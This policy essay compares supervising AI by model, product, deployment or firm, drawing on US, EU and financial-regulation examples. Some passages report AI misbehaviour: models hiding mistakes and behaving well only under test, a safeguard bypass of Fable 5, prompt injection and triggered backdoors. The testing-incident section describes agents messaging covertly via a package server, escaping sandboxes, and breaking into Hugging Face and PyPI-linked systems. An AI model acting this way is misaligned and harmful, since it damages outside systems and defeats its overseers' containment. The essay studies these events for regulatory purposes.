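The United States government has moved towards testing for capability directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its successor in this area, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, has no compute threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Instead, officials develop a classified benchmark for skill at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

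This approach would catch a small model with unusual hacking skills, which a compute threshold would miss. It would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen. In August the White House said the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers. If that is right, it would not cover Developer C's model, however skilled, because Developer C is foreign.

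Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on them. But it also means a developer has to ask whether the order covers its model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government could have avoided this uncertainty. Export-control officials have long published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that bring a product under review while keeping their own assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes the same for AI, with a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by secret tests.

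US Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would make access compulsory. A provider would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release, and enter the model in a registry. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board would decide which capabilities qualify. The definition includes systems that combine several models, so it would cover the pair of cooperating models that the EU's count leaves out.

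The words "could be modified" cover open-weight models like C's, which strangers will certainly modify. But the phrase may cover too much, because almost any model could become dangerous with enough further training. Biden's order had a similar phrase but covered only models that someone could "easily" modify. Warner's bill leaves out "easily", so the board would have to set a limit.

The NSA would offer advice after testing a model but could not block its release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill does not specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days, or how to settle a disagreement over the results. The law firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session. Neither the bill nor the order would apply to Developer B, because both give officials access before a release and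 B has no plans to release a model.

### Do capability triggers reward developers for not looking?

If finding a dangerous skill in its model brings a developer new duties, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This objection applies strongly to Executive Order 14409, because a developer that stays out of the framework may never learn that its model qualifies, and the order doesn't penalize staying out. Informal pressure may partly make up for this. De Mooy describes a process in which developers probably found resisting worse for them than complying, during a period when an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. But a supervisor cannot count on such pressure to be consistent.

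Warner's bill is better protected against developers skipping tests, at least on paper, because coverage would depend on what a model can do, whatever its developer knows. Officials could also examine a model after its release and discover that it should have gone to the NSA first. But the penalties are weak. The attorney general would have to give the developer seven days' notice, and the developer could avoid enforcement by withdrawing the model and handing over access. The minimum fine of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year, or about 0.7% of Developer A's revenue. Unless a court imposed much more than the minimum, A might sensibly release a model before finding out whether the bill covers it.

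The EU's compute presumption reverses the incentive to avoid testing. A provider that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to evaluate it whether or not it suspects a risk, and can escape the presumption only by producing evidence about the model's capabilities. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold even as compute becomes a worse guide to capability, because the threshold only has to identify who must test. The incentive to avoid testing remains below the threshold, where the maker of a small distilled model has no duty to test it for systemic risk. A capability test that officials can run themselves is more useful there.

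### What only a test of the model can show

Suppose Developer A trains two models with the same amount of compute, the same staff and the same safety procedures, but only one of them can break into a hospital's network without help. Developer A also finds that one of the two tends to hide its mistakes from the people who check its work. An examiner who knew everything about the developer's finances, management and computing budget would still have to test the models to discover these differences.

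Testing the model is also different from testing the product, because a product comes with safeguards. Biden's order covered models with dangerous skills even if safeguards kept ordinary users from using those skills, and the European Commission takes the same position when a provider contests the presumption of systemic risk. If the NSA had the weights, as Warner's bill would require, it could run A's model without A's filters. Bank supervisors would call this an estimate of gross risk, before any allowance for the firm's controls. This estimate matters most where somebody could remove those controls, as a thief could with B's model and anyone can with C's.

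Finding a dangerous ability in a model is stronger evidence than failing to find one. An examiner who gets a model to break into a test network has shown that the model can do it. If the examiner fails, the model may still have the ability, because the examiner may have lacked the time or skill to draw it out or may not have let the model reason for long enough. The record of a pass should therefore include how much compute the examiner allowed for each attempt. Timing also matters. If examiners find a dangerous skill in C's next model a week before C publishes the weights, C can still withhold them, but a week after publication there would be thousands of copies that nobody can recall.

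## What does supervision by product or by deployment catch and miss?

Most customers use a model only through a product, in a setting such as a hospital or a bank. A supervisor who ranks products can check whether the safeguards work, and one who ranks deployments can assess how much harm a mistake would do in a particular setting. Both kinds of supervision usually start when customers get access, so they tend to miss what a developer does with a model before then.

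### Drugs and aircraft

Drug regulators approve individual products. An American company tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it on people. Three phases of trials usually follow. The first mainly tests safety in a small group. The second tests for a useful dose and early signs of benefit, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Doctors can still prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, so the FDA has only loose control over deployment.

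Ball and Ramakrishnan think this method suits drugs much better than frontier AI. Drug development takes years and changes little from one year to the next, and what a company does after making a drug rarely makes that drug more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. AI products are more like a bank's, because a developer can change the model or its filters at any time, and attackers keep looking for ways around the filters. If Developer A updated its main product every two weeks and each review took 30 days, it would release two more versions before reviewers finished with the first. Reviewers could look only at major changes, as the FDA does when a company alters how it makes a drug, but they would then have to define a major change, which is no easier for products than for models.

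Aviation regulators use several units of supervision at once. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft and separately certifies that the manufacturer can build copies that match it. Each finished aircraft also gets its own certificate. An airline needs a separate certificate, which covers areas such as training, maintenance and flight operations.

These separate approvals let officials act on the part of the system that failed. Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The fault was in the design, so the FAA grounded every 737 MAX in the country. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing when the plane left the factory. That was a manufacturing failure, and the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production while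 it examined the company's quality controls. If an airline neglects maintenance, the FAA can suspend that airline and let others keep flying the same type of aircraft.

An AI regime could copy much of this, with one approval for A's product, another for A's procedures and a third for the hospital that uses the product. The manufacturer's certificate would have to change the most, because a manufacturer can leave a bolt out of any aircraft it builds, whereas a developer can make perfect copies of its software for almost nothing. A's equivalent certificate would have to cover how A changes its products and protects its weights.

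### The FDA's attempt to assess companies instead

The FDA has tried to shift its supervision from products to firms. Medical software changes much faster than drugs or pacemakers, and in 2017 the agency began a pilot called Pre-Cert to find out whether it could assess a software developer once and then review its products more lightly. More than 100 companies applied, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

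Under the design, officials would first appraise the firm on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what the FDA called a proactive culture. They would then consider how much harm each piece of software could do. A firm that did well could sell low-risk software without prior review and get a shorter review for riskier software. In return, it would give the FDA data on how the software performed in use. The firm would therefore have been the main unit of supervision, but the product and its deployment would still have mattered.

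American device law constrained the pilot because it requires the FDA to judge individual devices. In 2018, three senators asked what authority the agency had to do anything else. To stay within its powers, the FDA ran the pilot through an existing route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device, but few products fitted that route. The agency also could not require participants to supply more information than the law already demanded. In its final report, in September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach was impractical under its existing powers and that a new system would need legislation. It also reported that it had been unable to try the approach on a broad sample of devices.

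Pre-Cert therefore ended without showing whether a company that does well in an appraisal goes on to make safer products, which is what an AI supervisor would most want to know. It did show that officials need the right statute before they change the unit they supervise. It also suggests that an appraisal would go out of date quickly, since Google bought Fitbit, a participant, before the pilot was over, and Pear, another participant, filed for bankruptcy the year after it ended.

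### Rules for particular uses

Regulating deployments starts from what people do with AI. Alongside its rules for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act has rules for two groups of "high-risk" uses. The first is stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second is AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

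Neither set of rules applies yet. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that it moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The law also added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for those bans.

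A system used in a listed field is not automatically high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants qualifies, but one that only puts their CVs into a standard format may not. Duties for high-risk systems are split between provider and deployer, much as aviation splits them between manufacturer and operator. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its data and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and watch for problems. This split is awkward for general-purpose products, because an employer that sets up A's chat product to rank applicants can legally become the provider, with a provider's duties for a model it did not build.

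Texas considered a broader scheme in House Bill 1709. The first draft would have covered developers, distributors and users of AI, but exempted users that were small businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that all three groups would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on whether, or on what terms, a person got services or opportunities such as insurance, health care or a job. Legislators in at least a dozen other states proposed bills based on the same framework. Texas dropped the draft in March 2025, and the narrower law it passed that year mostly prohibits deliberate misuse.

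The problem was the bill's definition of a decision, which included any small choice that could materially affect the final one. Under that definition, an employer might need an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a chatbot. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example of the first case. The bill exempted small businesses, but the point holds for larger employers.

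### What a hospital can see

The case for rules at the point of use is that harm depends heavily on context. Suppose a hospital uses A's product to sort 50,000 referral letters a year, of which 5,000 are urgent, and the product marks 1% of the urgent ones as routine. Most of those 50 patients may still be seen in time if a nurse rereads the routine pile, but none will be if the hospital has cut the nurse's job to pay for the software. The same error rate might be acceptable in a tool that sorts holiday photographs. An examiner at A's headquarters could measure the error rate but would know nothing about the nurse. A health regulator would know to ask whether anyone rereads the routine pile, and would also know which delays are dangerous.

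In theory, rules of this kind also leave developers free to experiment, because the duties fall on particular uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this is cheaper overall. Someone has to write the assessments, and users who expect a burden may not adopt the product, which also hurts its developer. Large companies would probably leave the decision to adopt to senior managers, although new general-purpose technologies tend to spread through experiments by more junior employees. If 5,000 companies each spent 40 hours assessing A's product, the total would be 200,000 hours, about 100 people's work for a year, and none of the companies could examine how A trained the model.

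Much of this is an objection to how HB 1709 was drafted. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an assessment could be reasonable where an insurer lets AI decide claims or a bank lets it decide loans, and a short list of uses would avoid most of the absurd cases. But to write such a list, legislators have to predict which uses will matter. The EU's list would cover an AI system that decides who gets a loan, while it would help much less with a kind of business that nobody had thought of when the Act passed.

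Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model that has learned to deceive people probably learned to do so in training, and a customer has little chance of detecting or correcting this. The customer may even be the victim, if the model defrauds or blackmails its users. A hospital can compare the product's sorting with a doctor's and find the 1%, and an employer can check whether a tool rejects more women than men, but neither can easily discover that the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

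Separate assessments also miss failures that hit many customers at once. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page to trick an AI agent that reads it, or plant text in training data that makes a model malfunction much later, when a particular event triggers it. If either method works on A's product in one hospital, it may well work in every other hospital and bank that uses the product. Each customer could assess its own use carefully and accurately, and all of them would still fail at the same time. Bank supervisors faced a similar problem with the 300 small lenders that had the same property loans.

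### Models that nobody outside can use

Developer B has no customers, so a supervisor who ranked products or looked for deployments among customers would have nothing to examine. But B's 60 employees use its model heavily to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for a successor.

Suppose B's model has learned to hide its mistakes, and B uses it to write some of the software that trains the next model and to check the results. The next model may inherit the habit, and B can't rely on the current model to report it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar case, in which a developer relies on a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what the developer intended) to build new models and monitor its cybersecurity and staff. If B started selling a product two generations later, an examiner could test the latest model but might never find out where the flaw came from.

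Employees may also work with a model before anyone has built the filters that customers would get. Dangers can arise from combinations of models that no product contains. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's strongest model can act on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, which a weaker model at the same company has. Each model might pass a test alone, but an employee could connect them in an afternoon. Harm can also occur before a release. In 2026 several models broke into real companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

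Rules triggered by release miss most of this. The EU's duties for general-purpose models probably miss B for this reason. The Act's rules for AI systems reach further. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they also apply when a provider puts a system into service, which includes using it oneself. A company that builds its own hiring tool can come under the high-risk rules without selling anything, but B probably does not, because AI research is not a listed use. Executive Order 14409 also counts its 30 days of voluntary government access back from a release. If A used a model internally for six months before releasing it, officials might see it only for the last month.

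A compute threshold can cover an unreleased model, but internal use can undermine the threshold too. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a more efficient design for its successor. If B's next model needed a tenth as much compute as the current one, it would take 2×10²⁵ FLOP and fall below a threshold of 10²⁶, although it might be more capable. A law could require a developer to notify officials when it first gives a model substantial internal work. Somebody would then have to decide when testing becomes use, and an official could hardly check that decision without access to the company.

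### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to three of the most capable AI products, mixing up nearly all the units of supervision. Anthropic had released two of the products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

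Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either product, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone.

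The third product was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its release to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users before the restriction | General public | Selected security partners | Not yet released |
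| What the government did | Required a licence for any foreign national's access | The same | Asked for a limited release |
| Authority | Export-control law | Export-control law | None that bound OpenAI |
| First access allowed | 1 July, general public | 26 June, some US organisations | 26 June, about 20 partners |
| Restriction ended | 30 June | 30 June | 9 July, public release |

The order to Anthropic formally controlled a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In practice, the order controlled access to the model, because officials counted a foreigner's remote use as an export even though the weights did not move. But the weakness that had alarmed officials was in one product's safeguards.

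The order in which access returned makes sense only if officials were considering deployments. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous product because it had fewer safeguards, but it came back first because its users were organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 had to wait for better filters because anyone could use it. A supervisor who looked only at the model would have had no reason to treat the two products differently.

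The order also covered use inside the company, which release-based rules seldom do. But it restricted that use by nationality, so an American employee could have kept using the model for research that a Canadian colleague had to stop. The second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5.

Commerce relied on two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets officials tell a company it needs a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person. The department had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside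 export controls, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to it. The legal basis therefore looks fairly weak. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

Controlling access works only if the developer keeps the weights. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions, because nobody can contain them after publication. Even if Developer C were American, an order like the one imposed on Anthropic would not have affected the copies already on other people's computers.

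Cutting off the model also stopped every harmless use of it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for Anthropic's models inside their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, some of which switch to the newest model automatically. A narrower order, aimed at the product's weakness, could for instance have required Anthropic to turn off answers about software vulnerabilities until it had fixed the filter.

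Anthropic argued that the weakness mattered little. It reported that other models, including several weaker ones, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but this is the right test for a product, because the harm from a broken safeguard depends on what the user gains beyond existing tools. The company has since proposed scoring such bypasses on how much capability they unlock, for how many tasks, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. The first two criteria roughly measure impact, and the last two likelihood.

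The fix shows how quickly a product can change while its model stays the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, so one conversation in Fable 5 can involve two models. A certificate for the product as it stood on 9 June would have been out of date by 1 July.

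OpenAI's restriction was formally voluntary. Officials at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the preview at the government's request and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", as Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports. But OpenAI decided on the restriction two weeks after a competitor lost its best products overnight. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread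 if they did not follow the voluntary route. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed that the order to Anthropic had gone out without a review by other departments, and said the law did not require one.

A dispute about one product's filter ended with continuing obligations on the firm. Commerce lifted the licence requirement on 30 June in return for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks in the two products, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for future models too. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

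## What does supervision by firm catch and miss?

The promises that ended the Fable 5 dispute bound Anthropic as a company, regardless of what it built later. Supervision by firm would make such company-wide obligations normal. Officials would choose a few developers and examine how each one trains, tests, secures and uses all its models, including those it never releases. This would cover Developer B, which rules for products and released models mostly miss. Officials could do much less about the copies of Developer C's weights, and they might still rate a careful company well even if its model is dangerous.

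### Risks that lie outside the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about models cannot address some of the most serious risks at a developer. A company that vets new staff badly may hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may also secretly abolish the internal safeguard that would have stopped the sabotage. An insider could take over the process for spotting worrying behaviour in models, which would corrupt the check on every later model. An examiner who tested only the current model would probably find nothing wrong.

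They also think firms are a more stable target for supervision. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had already pointed out that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. Future models may keep learning after release, which would make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly, and legislators who know little about machine learning can keep track of it. Firms can still change fast, as Silicon Valley Bank did, but a supervisor would know which company to inspect.

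Supervision by firm leaves open who the supervisor should be. In an earlier paper, Ball proposed government-authorised private bodies that developers could choose to join in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only work on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, so a company that spent $1 billion on software that only reads X-rays would not be covered. They suggest that legislators could instead count only spending on compute, or require both high spending and a large model.

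If all AI spending counts, the trigger covers Developers A and B but not C, which spends about $200 million a year. It covers B, which has no revenue or users, because it is based on what a company spends on research, not on what it sells.

The sample wording has a gap, though. If B cut its spending to $300 million this year and planned no increase, it would leave the regime next year while still using the same model. Legislators could close the gap by covering a developer for as long as it holds a model it trained while above the threshold, but the test would then depend partly on the model again.

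The two deliberately leave open most of what covered developers should have to do. They consider options ranging from simple disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They work out disclosure in the most detail because it shows how a firm-based law can avoid having to define what counts as a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered company to report at regular intervals, even if it had released nothing. Each report would state whether the company had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. The company would also disclose any major decision it made between reports that was likely to bring a large gain in capability or a risk of severe harm, whatever it called the decision.

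The European Commission would count repeated upgrades from one pre-training run as a single model. Under regular disclosure, the developer would have to report a large gain in hacking skill even if it called the change an upgrade. Someone would still have to decide which gains are "major", and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring them is hard. But examiners and developers would at least be disputing how dangerous a change is, rather than whether it counts as a new model.

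### Break-ins during testing

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most elaborate case, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agents (copies of the models, each working on its own exercise) had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package server. They used it to exchange messages, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server to get online. While looking for answers to the exercises, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on 41 of its servers.

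The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists several warnings that came before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of the package server, and shut it down |
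| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get online again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the break-in |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and the company later found a fourth, from January. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI,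 the main public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Meta then reported that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

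### Company process and model behaviour

The failure at OpenAI was clearly one of process. Staff had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about it or understand its importance, so they let the tests resume. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had made a similar mistake when they found the bank's weaknesses but acted on them too slowly.

The models' behaviour was a separate problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat and seldom gave up. There were 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the message board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer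 systems had become more common, and training had reinforced them.

Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong in its incidents. On 30 July it judged them closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model) than to a failure of the model. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. In its September assessment, it described these faults as biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

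The main evidence came from replaying parts of the Mythos 5 test with changed details. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. If it had attacked only because it believed this, clearer signs that the system was real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to mention real harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured by a newer research model that stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but in most replays that model continued.

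Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off, so the process failure was a necessary condition. The models' behaviour also mattered, because different models acted differently in the same situation. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates need to be read with caution because the newer models acted only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

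In its first account, Meta blamed only the process. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective. Anthropic's experience is a good reason to wait for that retrospective before concluding that the model behaved well.

### What would each unit have caught?

An examiner assigned to OpenAI would have had the best chance of preventing the Hugging Face break-in. The late May observation and the June alert both occurred inside the company weeks before the harm, and neither depended on a release. An examiner who asked for security alerts involving models could have questioned why the test was still running. Written disclosure alone might have failed, because a quarterly report at the end of June would have mentioned the message board only if the people who wrote it knew what the team had seen in May.

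How well supervision by model worked would have depended heavily on what triggered it. In late June, US officials were evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI wanted to release. A different model of similar scale, which OpenAI never meant to release, drove most of the break-in. A rule triggered by release would not have covered that model, but a compute threshold could have. Even then, the examiners would have needed the right test. Anthropic's pre-release examinations of its own models gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

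A product examiner would have found the results reassuring. Developers run these tests without the safeguards that customers get, to measure what a model can do. OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

A rule for particular uses would have missed the tests if it covered only customers, but legislators could make cybersecurity testing a regulated activity. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that calls for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. A rule that testers must check for an open internet connection before every run could have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It would have helped less at OpenAI, where the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about.

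Such a rule should also bind Irregular. An examiner at Anthropic and another at Meta would each have seen one company with one faulty test, and both might have missed that the faults came from the same supplier. The 300 small lenders pose the same problem. A supervisor of firms would need to review testing across all developers, or examine important suppliers directly, as American bank regulators do with the companies that run small banks' software.

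### Which of the conditions from finance hold?

In finance, several conditions support supervising by firm, and AI developers meet some of them better than others. They most clearly meet the condition that harm can come from a combination of activities inside one company. At OpenAI, training runs and tests shared a package server, agents had learned in training to leave messages on it, and security staff did not know what another team had seen. As with AIG, someone who examined only one of these might have thought the company safe. The few companies at the frontier are also easy to identify in advance, at least for now.

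Officials need to look at several parts of the firm together when they supervise staff vetting or the use of models in research, but they may not need to in every case. They could write a sound rule for sealing off a test by studying the test alone, so firm supervision does not remove the need for activity rules.

The incidents partly meet the burden that the US government failed to meet in the MetLife case, because they show how trouble at a developer affects outsiders. Officials would still struggle to estimate how likely a much worse event is, and nobody has measured whether supervising an AI developer makes such an event less likely.

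The remaining condition is that some regulator can inspect the whole company and impose binding rules on it. In the EU, lawyers now disagree about whether the Commission has that power over unreleased models.

### The EU's research exemption

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. MLex (2026) notes that real-world testing falls outside this exemption, but that the Act is unclear about what happens when a supposedly sealed test reaches real systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for reading the exemption narrowly, so that it ends once a developer deploys a system, even internally. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, partly supports a broader reading, since it generally exempts purely internal use such as Developer B's.

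Officials have suggested more than one way around the exemption. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who offered a different theory, that the Act does not cover the testing phase but applies once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market. The Commission would then have little power to prevent an escape, though it could punish one afterward.

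The two companies' positions may also differ from model to model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, and agents running it took part in the Hugging Face break-in over the following days. If that release included the EU, an exemption for work before a model reaches the market would be hard to apply to Sol, though it might still cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. A law triggered by the firm's spending would give OpenAI the same duties for both models.

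The Commission made its first formal requests for information on 29 August, covering security and outside evaluation among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. People familiar with the plans said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory covers conduct before the escape itself and comes closest to supervising the firm. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced proceedings and was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently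 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Splitting a company to avoid the threshold

A developer could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting into several companies. If B divided its $1.2 billion budget equally among three companies, each would spend $400 million and none would reach the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing law already has ways to deal with this. Banking regulators use common-control tests, which treat companies under the same control as one. Labour law has a similar test for nominally separate businesses that operate as a single employer, and courts can sometimes disregard a sham company and hold its owners responsible. Because there are so few frontier companies, officials would probably notice if one split into three.

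A common-control test works well against sham splits between companies, but it does not help when independent companies really do divide the work. Irregular is an independent company, so the test would not add its spending to Anthropic's or Meta's. If developers moved more of their testing or training to outside contractors, a supervisor would also need authority over those contracts.

### Dangerous capability below the threshold

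Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that smaller companies will soon have dangerous models too. Ball's earlier paper estimated that a capability costs about a tenth as much a year after it first appears. At that pace, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after, which many companies could afford. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of its escaped agents. C is already below the threshold, and the 300 companies that build on its weights are much further below it.

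They reply that the largest developers would still need special supervision, because new dangers would appear there first and be most severe there. A supervisor who knew those companies well could also warn everyone else what to expect. But they admit that they have no very good answer for the risks behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had a dangerous capability, a separate firm-based regime might cover them. If almost anyone could have it, governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would seriously reduce personal liberty and might not work unless other countries did the same. They are more confident in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

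This accepts most of the objection. Supervision by firm would allow time to prepare for a capability's spread, but possibly only a year or two.

### Good paperwork and a dangerous model

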